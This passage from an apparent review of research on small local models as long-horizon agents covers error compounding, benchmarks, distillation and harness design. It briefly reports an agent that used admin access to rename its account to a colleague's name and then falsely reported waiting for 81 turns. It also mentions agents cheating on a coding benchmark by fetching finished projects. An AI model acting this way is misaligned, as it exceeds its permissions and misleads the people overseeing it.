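| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

An improvement from 95% to 99% accuracy looks small on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks five times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this relationship and uses it to argue that short tests understate progress. A local model can therefore look nearly as good as a frontier model on single calls and fall far behind on a task that needs fifty.

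The formula assumes that errors are fatal, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice a mistake and put it right. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate per step rises from p to

p + (1 − p)r

With p at 95% and r at 0.8, this comes to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The agent then has even odds of completing 69 steps, compared with 14 without repairs. Repairing only half the errors still roughly doubles the length, to 27 steps. A developer can therefore help an agent complete much longer tasks without lowering the model's error rate, as long as the agent notices its errors and can still undo them. This is easy when the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, because the harness rejects the call, but much harder when it puts a calendar entry in the wrong month.

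The assumption that steps are independent often fails. In the comparison with GPT-5, Gemma 4 26B passed all the single-call tasks but only 73% of the two-call chains. It should have passed nearly all the chains if the calls were independent, but using the result of an earlier call makes the next one harder.

### Long tasks with the plan already given

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan or because they cannot carry out a plan, so they designed a task that required no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

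The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at first without written reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. After 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record in fewer than half its runs. Under the formula above, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, clearly worse than on its first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

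The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Models of over 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect for 100 turns when the record was flawless, but they too became less accurate when it was full of errors.

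Reasoning before each answer kept earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were just as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, no model could add more than six numbers at once with 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176. But long reasoning at each step can take minutes on a laptop, which makes this remedy slow for a home agent.

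Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before continuing, Gemma 3 improved at first but filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Adding up numbers is very different from office work, so Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of these failures resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording the same fruitless search. They counted any failure where earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones, so these figures are rough estimates.

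*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) followed up by testing nine models, mostly from 2024, on a task closer to real tool use. The agent had to follow a chain of links, and each tool call revealed only the next one. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded in more than a third of its runs with sixteen. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 runs, too few to rank the models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters even did better with sixteen links than with four.

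In Mittal's other tasks, which included keeping account balances, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, if a step counts as wrong whenever it builds on an earlier wrong value. Mittal also found that performance declined faster when the context was shortened. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who got better results when they hid all but the latest turns. The results probably differ because the tasks do. In Sinha's task, the running total contains everything the model needs to continue, whereas Mittal thinks that shortening the context removed earlier reasoning the agent still needed. An agent therefore takes a risk whether it keeps old messages or deletes them to save memory.

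Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks deserve less trust. They use the p<sup>n</sup> formula with a 61% success rate per step and give 42% for an eight-step task, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%.

### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

A separate debate concerns real software tasks, where steps are hard to define. METR's time horizons measure a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If so, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

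This is the p<sup>n</sup> formula in another form, and it predicts that the horizon at 80% success is about a third of the horizon at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that the 80% horizon was only a quarter to a sixth as long. In January 2026, Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the chance of failure to change during a task, and in the best fit it fell as the task went on. Ord accepted this less than two weeks later. On his revised view, agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

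*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) objects that the curve cannot show what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half 20%. At the first step, the average is 10.5%. After ten steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly on easy tasks. The average has therefore dropped to 3%, even though the chance of failure per step has not changed for any task.

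Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model passes half its runs on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are all equally hard, it should pass two attempts at the same task a quarter of the time. If it always passes some tasks and always fails the others, it should pass both attempts half the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no model whose chance of failure clearly falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, it seems to rise. In the newer release, this result disappears when Zhao analyzes tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated times separately. These findings all depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. A rising chance of failure might also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time.

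So p<sup>n</sup> is a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't suited to calculating how reliable an agent is on tasks much shorter or longer than those in the test. Zhao also mentions a more practical finding by Nguyen and Fithian. In METR's data, when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Rerunning a local agent unchanged after it has failed at a task is therefore unlikely to help much.

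### What the failures look like

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. In a single call, the model may invent a tool, supply a wrong value or produce output that the harness cannot read. If the user has left out a necessary detail, models tend to make up a plausible one when they should ask. For example, an agent told to book a dentist's appointment "next week" might pick a day without asking which one suits the user.

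Repeating a failed action is typical of longer tasks. In one paper that Albayaydh and colleagues review, programming agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and made the same failed calls again, and each repetition added useless text to the context. Stronger models do this less. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat them. The later models still struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information unprompted.

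Agents also lose track of constraints. On a 2024 benchmark for planning trips, GPT-4 often satisfied individual requirements, such as the budget, but only 0.6% of its plans satisfied all of them. Albayaydh and colleagues report about 10% for later reasoning models and 65% for the best combination of a model and a separate checking program. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) stresses that where agents break down also depends on the kind of work. A failure rate from trip planning therefore can't be assumed to apply to bookkeeping.

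An agent can also misjudge a situation and then ignore every sign of its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some program code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

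Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

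These figures do not give the recovery rate r from the formula above, because the study includes only failed runs and so omits those in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the task. The runs are also not specific to small models, and a language model annotated them. In 37 of the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could compare its annotations with human labels, the model placed the error before the step that people had marked as decisive. This may be partly because it had to answer a different question.

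Other work also suggests that agents are poor at finding their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents detected and repaired their own mistakes less well than they recognised mistakes from outside. This weakness may not shrink with capability as the repetition of failed actions did. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models may make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones may lie deeper in their understanding of the task, where self-checking is least likely to find them.

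Restoring an agent's memory to the moment before an error does not always solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. Restoring the memory also does not undo changes the agent has already made elsewhere, such as to the name on the administrator's account.

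## Coding, computer use and office work with models of about 30 billion parameters

Most of the tests described so far used artificial tasks. Developers also publish scores on tests that resemble paid work, where the best models that run on a gaming PC do well at some jobs and badly at others. Meta's Muse Glimmer solves about three quarters of the software problems in one well-known test but handles fewer than a quarter of the customer requests in a simulated bank.

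### What the tests ask of an agent

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the code to solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Pro has 731 similar tasks that usually need larger changes. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers a wider range of work, with 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security.

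In OSWorld-Verified, the agent operates a Linux desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Meta used 361 tasks, allowed up to 200 steps for each and kept only the latest 19 screenshots in the context. After each task, a program checks the state of the computer, for example whether a file has the right contents.

GAIA2 is the benchmark closest to the dentist errand. The agent works in simulated everyday apps, including email, a calendar and shopping. New messages and other events arrive while it works, and it has to notice them and adapt. The 800 tasks also test how it handles deadlines and ambiguous requests. A language model judges the result by comparing the agent's actions with a reference solution.

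MCP-Atlas gives the agent 500 questions to answer and access to more than 20 tool servers, such as GitHub and Notion. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain.

In τ³-Banking, the agent works in customer service for an online bank. It talks to a simulated customer and has to search policy guides, help pages and compliance procedures for the rules that apply to the customer's request.

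The GDPval-AA test has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and the agent must deliver finished files. It produces an Elo rating, as in chess, instead of a percentage. In Humanity's Last Exam, the model must answer questions that even experts find hard, without using tools.

### Three models compared

The scores in this table come from *Muse Glimmer 30B*. All three models wrote out their reasoning before acting.

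| Test | Who ran it | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Meta, but Alibaba for Qwen | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Meta | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Artificial Analysis | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Meta | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| GAIA2 | Meta | 43.3 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | Meta | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
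| τ³-Banking | Artificial Analysis | 23.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 953 | 811 | 1141 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 |

Gemma comes last in every row except the final one, where the differences are tiny. Muse Glimmer is better with tool servers and bank customers, while Qwen3.6-27B is better at the command line, on the desktop and at producing office documents. On the usual Elo scale, Qwen's 188-point lead on GDPval-AA means a judge would prefer its work to Muse Glimmer's about three times out of four.

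Small differences in the table mean little. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the margin is nearly four points, larger than Qwen's 1.2-point lead over Muse Glimmer. Qwen's SWE-bench Verified score also comes from Alibaba Cloud's own announcement of the model, so the two companies may have used different harnesses.

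### Qwen3.8-27B and the comparison with the frontier

Qwen3.8-27B has as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B and runs on the same computers. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says the newer model is much better at nearly everything. The team's table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's frontier model from early 2026.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
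| SWE-bench Pro, corrected tasks | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 (see below) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 13.3 | 42.2 | not given |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam, first attempt | 10.6 | 20.4 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Few of these comparisons between Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model and Opus 4.6 are on equal terms, which casts doubt on the smaller model's remarkable lead at operating a computer. Terminal-Bench is the closest match because the version and harness are the same, and Opus leads there by five points. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but took Opus's score from Anthropic, so Opus was probably tested on the uncorrected tasks. Qwen does not describe its setup for OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, and CoWorkBench is Qwen's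 own test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen used GPT-4o as the judge, while Artificial Analysis uses only the text questions, so Opus's 40.0 is not comparable with the scores in Meta's table.

Opus 4.6 is also no longer among the best models, and neither company compares its local model with a newer frontier model, so Qwen3.8's scores don't show how far it is from the best models of late 2026. The scores also come from Qwen3.8's own developer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, was still waiting for independent results two days after the release.

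### Is it rules, length or missing knowledge?

In Meta's table, models of this size seem strong on short coding tasks with a clear check, and weak on long, rule-governed procedures and on questions that need rare knowledge. Other results from the same models support only part of this pattern.

Muse Glimmer can usually follow rules that are included in its instructions. On TauBench, an older customer-service test that provides the rules this way, it passed 78% of the airline tasks, 87% of the retail tasks and 94% of the telephone-support tasks. In τ³-Banking, the agent has to find the rules first. Reading long documents does not seem to be the obstacle, because Muse Glimmer correctly answered 80% of the questions in a test where the documents were already in its context. It may stop searching too early, since nothing in the bank's files would show that it had missed a rule.

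Another possible explanation is that developers have had two years to train models on tasks like those in the original τ-bench, which dates from 2024, and that the newer test is harder. The weakness also appears in models that run on company servers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google runs on its own servers, scored 18% on τ³-Banking, lower than Muse Glimmer (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

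Task length alone does not explain the failures either. The three models scored between 58 and 76 on OSWorld, which allows 200 steps, but a Gemma model of similar size failed every ten-step plan in AgentFloor. On a desktop, each new screenshot shows the agent what its last click did, which makes mistakes easier to notice.

Coding is a less reliable strength than SWE-bench Verified scores suggest. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 on that benchmark but 13.3 on DeepSWE. Muse Glimmer passed about half of Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer (High) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives it 1% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 7% on AutomationBench-AA, another recent test. Inkling, a Thinking Machines model with a higher overall score, also got 1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test may be too hard for most models, so Muse Glimmer's 1% does not measure how far it trails the frontier.

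Models of this size are weak on rare knowledge, but Humanity's Last Exam measures this poorly because it also tests reasoning. Qwen3.8 gained almost seven points on it without gaining any parameters. AA-Omniscience is a better measure. It asks factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B, against −10 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, Gemma scored 23% and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 18%. Artificial Analysis concludes that factual recall depends on parameter count and that longer reasoning cannot make up for having fewer parameters.

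Models of similar size can differ widely in how often they admit that they don't know something. When Muse Glimmer failed to give the right answer on AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong one in 82% of cases and declined to answer in the rest. Qwen3.6-27B, which is slightly smaller, gave a wrong answer in 49% of such cases. This difference must come mostly from training. Muse Glimmer's total score is −33. If that score and the 82% figure come from the same version of the test, it answered about 27% of the questions correctly and 60% wrongly, and declined 13%.

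An agent can look up facts it lacks, and Muse Glimmer scored 74.6 on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. But it must first detect that it needs to search. If it doesn't, someone who asks about an obscure tax rule may get a confident guess, even when a search would have found the right page.

These models do best when the task supplies the information they need and the computer shows them the effect of each step, and worse when they have to discover what is missing. Whether the task involves coding matters less. This pattern fits most of the scores, although differences in difficulty between the tests could explain some of them.

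### Why the scores may flatter local models

Developers choose which tests to publish and how to run them. Among the agent, coding and tool-use tests in Meta's report, Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6-27B on five of the six that Meta ran for both models, but on only two of the four that Artificial Analysis ran. Ten tests are too few to prove that Meta's testing favored its own model, and one result suggests the opposite. On OSWorld-Verified, Meta gave Qwen3.6-27B a score of 75.6, while Qwen reported 63.9 for the same model. Qwen3.6-27B is ten points ahead of Muse Glimmer in Meta's table but two points behind it in Qwen's.

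The harness may account for much of this. Meta tested Qwen3.6 with a set of desktop actions that Anthropic designed for Claude, and Gemma with a different set from Google. A person who installs the same model with another harness could get a result well above or below the published score.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. Meta says it screened all its benchmarks for contamination, meaning test material in the training data. But part of Muse Glimmer's training data consisted of tasks in simulated "universes" of email, calendars and documents. Their design followed the research project that produced GAIA2, and they shared categories with that test, including execution, search, adaptability and time. Some of the training examples used OpenClaw, the harness in which Meta then ran GAIA2. This is a sensible way to train a home assistant, but it makes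 GAIA2 more similar to Muse Glimmer's training data than an unfamiliar job would be. The benefit can't have been enormous, since Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6 on GAIA2 by only 3.3 points.

Private tests carry a similar risk. Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points on QwenSWEBench, the Qwen team's own coding test, but trailed it by about five points on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench, two coding tests from outside the company.

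Some benchmark tasks are faulty. If a task's hidden test rejects correct solutions, every model fails it, which lowers scores and narrows the gap between strong and weak models. For example, if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that solves 70% of the sound tasks scores 63%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 27. Agents can also cheat on some benchmarks. On NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent has to write a whole software project, Qwen blocked certain download commands so that the agent couldn't fetch the finished project from the internet.

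Artificial Analysis gives Muse Glimmer an Intelligence Index of 17 on its page comparing the model with Inkling, but 6 on its *Muse Glimmer* page. The difference is probably because the company revises the tests in the index from time to time, so a score is of little use without the index version.

### From the test to a laptop

A home user rarely reproduces the developer's conditions. Compression is one difference. Meta found that it lowered scores by less than one point on average across 15 tests, but users sometimes report worse results. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running Qwen models in his small software business on a workstation card, which has far more memory than a gaming card. He says the card paid for itself within two or three months, but he still does not trust the model to work unsupervised. The worst problems he reports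 are that it gets stuck in endless loops and makes things up, and he finds both most common in models compressed to fit a consumer card. This is one person's experience, but Meta's average could easily hide an occasional endless loop.

Time is a bigger difference. Qwen allowed its models up to eight hours per task on QwenSWEBench and a context of 256,000 tokens. Willison ran a 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B on his own machines, a 128 GB MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark. With the program's default context of 8,192 tokens, the model used up the whole context reasoning about simple problems. After he raised the limit, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, writing 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output at about 20 tokens per second. An agent that reasoned at this length before every action would need about seven hours for 20 steps.

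The user can reduce the reasoning effort, and on some tasks this barely lowers the score. Muse Glimmer scored 76.0 on SWE-bench Verified at its high setting and 74.6 at its lowest. The same change lowered its score from 65.9 to 58.7 on OSWorld-Verified and from 94.7 to 69.7 on a mathematics competition. The Qwen team warns that less reasoning does not always save time, because the agent may make more mistakes and have to try again.

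### One success or five in a row

Most of these scores are averages over single attempts. Meta ran each SWE-bench task four times and reported the average success rate. Someone who relies on an agent every day needs to know what share of tasks it completes on every attempt, which the average does not measure.

Two agents that each average 76% on the same 100 tasks would get the same score in Meta's table, but they can differ widely in how many tasks they do correctly five days in a row. An agent that always succeeds at 76 of the tasks and always fails at the other 24 would do 76 reliably. If an agent instead has a 76% chance of success on every task each day, its probability of doing a given task correctly on all five days is 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or about 25%, so it would do only about 25 of the tasks correctly every day.

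Real agents lie somewhere between these extremes. METR's data suggest that they are often closer to the first, since repeated runs mostly had the same outcome. That would be good news for users, who could find out which tasks an agent can do and give it only those. But METR's runs came from other models and tasks. The original τ-bench paper proposed a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts, and Meta could have calculated it from its existing runs.

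Some developers report the opposite, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Qwen reports pass@3 on one of its tests. This measure is reasonable when a person or program can pick out the good attempt, but bad for an agent that sends emails, because the emails from failed attempts are sent too.

### Missing time horizons

Nobody can read a time horizon off the scores above. To obtain one, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One can write the curve as

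P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h / 4<sup>1/b</sup>, so with b = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A single benchmark average cannot determine both h and b, even if the human times for its tasks are known.

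We found no measured time horizon, from METR or anyone else, for any current model under about 40 billion parameters. METR mainly aims to track the frontier. When it moved to its present set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) left out some older models partly because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. Small local models would usually be left out for the same reason.

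## How far training and supporting software make up for small size

Small models may fail at long tasks because they have too few parameters, or because their makers have not yet trained and equipped them well enough. The cause affects how soon the missing abilities could arrive, because people would have to buy new hardware to run larger models but can download better weights or a better harness to the PC they already own. Qwen3.8-27B's large gains over a predecessor of the same size suggest that size is not the whole explanation.

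### How Muse Glimmer learned from a larger model

As *Muse Glimmer 30B* explains, Meta used its larger model Muse Spark as a teacher throughout training. The student, Muse Glimmer, began by imitating the teacher's token probabilities. In ordinary training, a model reads text and learns to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. If a sentence reads "The dentist can see you on Tuesday", the model learns only that "Tuesday" was right here. A teacher's probabilities also tell it that "Monday" would have been just as plausible and "banana" would not. The usual measure of how far the student is from matching them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

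D = Σ p<sub>teacher</sub>(x) × ln( p<sub>teacher</sub>(x) / p<sub>student</sub>(x) )

The sum runs over the possible next tokens x, and D is zero when the two models agree. At each position, Meta recorded Muse Spark's values for only its top 256 tokens, out of some 200,000. Cutting the list short distorts the probabilities, so Meta switched to ordinary training on the actual next token for the last 5% of this stage. An outsider distilling a closed model usually sees only its text, not its probabilities.

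Meta then trained Muse Glimmer on records of tasks that Muse Spark had completed. Meta kept only records that scored above a threshold and favored those from late in Muse Spark's training. Each record contains the request, the reasoning, the tool calls with their results and the final answer, so Muse Glimmer learns how to carry out a whole task.

When a student trained only on such records works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and these lead to situations that the records rarely contain. Meta's next step, on-policy distillation, addresses this. Muse Glimmer attempts a task, and for every token of the attempt, Muse Spark computes the probabilities it would have assigned to possible tokens at that point. If Muse Glimmer opens the wrong letter, Muse Spark's probabilities for the next tokens may favor going back to the search. The student therefore practices recovering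 from its own mistakes, which should raise the share of errors it repairs.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, making it more likely to repeat what scored well. However, one score at the end of a long task does not show which action was wrong. Meta found that on-policy distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning without the distillation, though the body of its report gives no scores for the comparison.

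### Why some early mistakes survive this training

The teacher's advice gets worse when the student has gone badly astray, which is when it would help most. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) finds that small errors add up over several turns until the situation is unfamiliar to the teacher as well. It proposes guiding the student closely at first and gradually withdrawing the guidance. *SOD* (2026) reports the same problem with wrong tool calls in small models, and adjusts how strongly the student imitates the teacher at each step.

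*PivotOPD* (2026) traces failed runs to an early "pivotal" mistake. Standard on-policy distillation eliminated most failures in which the agent never finished, but failures from pivotal mistakes persisted throughout training. A few turns of guidance after the mistake could still rescue many of these runs. *PivotOPD* therefore trains the student model jointly to avoid such mistakes and to recover from them, using two versions of the KL divergence.

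A small example shows why it needs both. Suppose the teacher, after a wrong turn, would check its last step 60% of the time and carry on 40% of the time, while the student checks only 1% of the time. The formula above gives 2.1, or 3.5 if the student checks only 0.1% of the time, so training pushes hard toward the neglected action. Swapping teacher and student in the formula gives nearly equal results, 0.86 and 0.91, because this "reverse" version weights each action by how often the student takes it. It works well against a mistake the student makes often, but gives little weight to a useful action the student almost never tries. *PivotOPD* uses the reverse version for prevention and the original one for recovery.

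### AgenticQwen's training loops

In *AgenticQwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a large model mainly to write and grade exercises. They trained two Qwen3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Qwen3-235B simulated the users and tools, and scored each attempt by the share of subgoals completed. More exercises of the same kind soon stopped helping, so the researchers built two loops that made the exercises harder after every round.

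One loop collects problems, mainly in mathematics, that the model got wrong. Qwen3-235B rewrites them into harder variants and solves each variant three times. The researchers keep a variant only if all three answers agree.

The other loop turns linear workflows into branching ones. An exercise might begin as finding a flight, booking it and confirming it. The large model adds branches, such as searching for a train when the flight is sold out, and then writes a new exercise in which the flight is sold out. Some simulated users also try to mislead the agent. In one exercise, a coach asks the agent to nominate a student for a sports team and claims the academic office has confirmed the student's eligibility, but the records show grades below the required level and a disciplinary hold. The agent has to refuse to nominate the student but still make a harmless change to the student's profile.

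The table shows results after three rounds, with about 100,000 training examples in total. The average covers three sets of customer-service tasks and four sets of tool-use tasks.

| Model | Average | Telephone support | Tool use with long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 47.4 | 53.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 31.6 | 45.5 |
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.5 |
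| Qwen3-235B | 52.0 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model doubled its average score and almost matched a model about thirty times its size. Some of the gain probably comes from training exercises that closely resemble the customer-service test, with simulated users, tools and written policies. The untrained models also ran with written reasoning switched off, and switching it on might have produced part of the gain.

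The improvement was smaller on web research, which made up less than a tenth of the training data. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, both trained models scored 41.7%, compared with 37.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model without this training and 48.5% for Qwen3-235B. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended work and very long contexts remain difficult for small models. They attribute part of the gap to their models' 40,000-token limit.

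The context limit looks fixable, since Muse Glimmer accepts at least 128,000 tokens. *The Horizon Gap* also points out that a task with many steps doesn't necessarily need a long context, because a harness can summarize earlier work. Open-ended work is harder to teach with this training method, which needs exercises with subgoals that a grader can check. Much open-ended work has no such subgoals that anyone could list in advance.

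Lyu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because scores were approaching those of Qwen3-235B and they expected little gain from more rounds. Replacing Qwen3-235B with a stronger model might allow higher scores, but they did not try this.

### Moving the difficulty into the harness

A developer can also change the software around a model without changing its weights. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, do this automatically for seven routine business tasks.

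Their optimizer runs the small model on a batch of examples and records every tool call and result. Gemini reads the records of the failures, the harness's code, and notes on earlier repair attempts. It then edits the harness, for example by rewriting the instructions, adding or removing tools, or inserting a check that runs whenever the model calls a certain tool. If the new version does better on the same batch, the optimizer tests it on separate examples and keeps it if it improves on earlier versions.

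In one task, the agent had to collect equipment requests, compare them with department budgets and reply to the managers. Google's Gemma 4 26B, the model that rivaled GPT-5 in AgentFloor, got 75% of cases right with a general harness. After 23 rounds of editing, the harness gave the model a fixed step-by-step plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice, and the model's accuracy rose to 98.3%.

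| Task | Gemma, general harness | Gemma, adapted harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance audit | 91.7% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Budget approval | 75.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 5.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Website tests | 9.9% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Stock alerts | 5.0% | 58.9% | 86.7% |
| Code restructuring | 32.2% | 65.0% | 86.1% |
| Website management | 1.1% | 45.6% | 76.7% |
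| Average | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89.7% |

Adaptation significantly improved the performance of three small models in 16 of 21 combinations of model and task, and closed the gap with Gemini in seven. Gemini ran without an adapted harness, so the comparison shows that a small model can do some of these tasks, but not that it is as capable as Gemini.

Gemma with its adapted harness cost about 7 cents per case, compared with $1.74 for Gemini. Yang and colleagues put the cost of adaptation at $20, which they say pays for itself after 13 cases on average. But they ran the optimizer three times for each combination and kept the best result, so adaptation actually cost $60 and broke even after about 39 cases.

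Yang and colleagues tested each harness only on new cases of the same task. Even within a task, variety reduced the benefit. In two of the tasks, accuracy with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% in the version with the fewest distinct workflows to 68.0% in the version with the most. The changes also do not transfer cleanly between models. Ministral 3 8B needed new tools because it had trouble editing files, while a Qwen model sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers have to repeat the process for each new model.

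The adapted harness often contains a plan that the small model could not have made itself. A frontier model worked out the procedure, and the small model only had to follow it. In AgentFloor, by contrast, telling small models to plan before acting lowered their scores. Someone could therefore use a company's model once to build a harness and then run it offline with a local model. The company could refuse to help build the harness, but it would not see the later runs.

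### Whether better software helps small models more

EffGen is a harness for small models that needs no adjustment for each task. It shortens instructions, estimates a request's difficulty before starting, splits difficult requests into parts and manages the agent's memory. In *EffGen*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested it with Qwen2.5 models on 13 benchmarks. They report that it beat the next-best option by 13.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.0 points at 32 billion, and conclude that smaller models benefit more than larger ones from a well-designed harness.

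| Parameters | Model alone | With EffGen | Gain over model alone | Gain over next-best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.3% | 47.4% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 63.1% | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| 32 billion | 58.3% | 71.0% | 12.7 | 6.0 |

EffGen's gain over the model alone is almost the same at every size, so it left the gap between the smallest and largest models almost unchanged, at 23.5 points instead of 24.0. The last column shrinks because the rival harnesses work better with large models. With the smallest model, all of them did worse than no harness. Small models therefore depend more on a harness that suits them.

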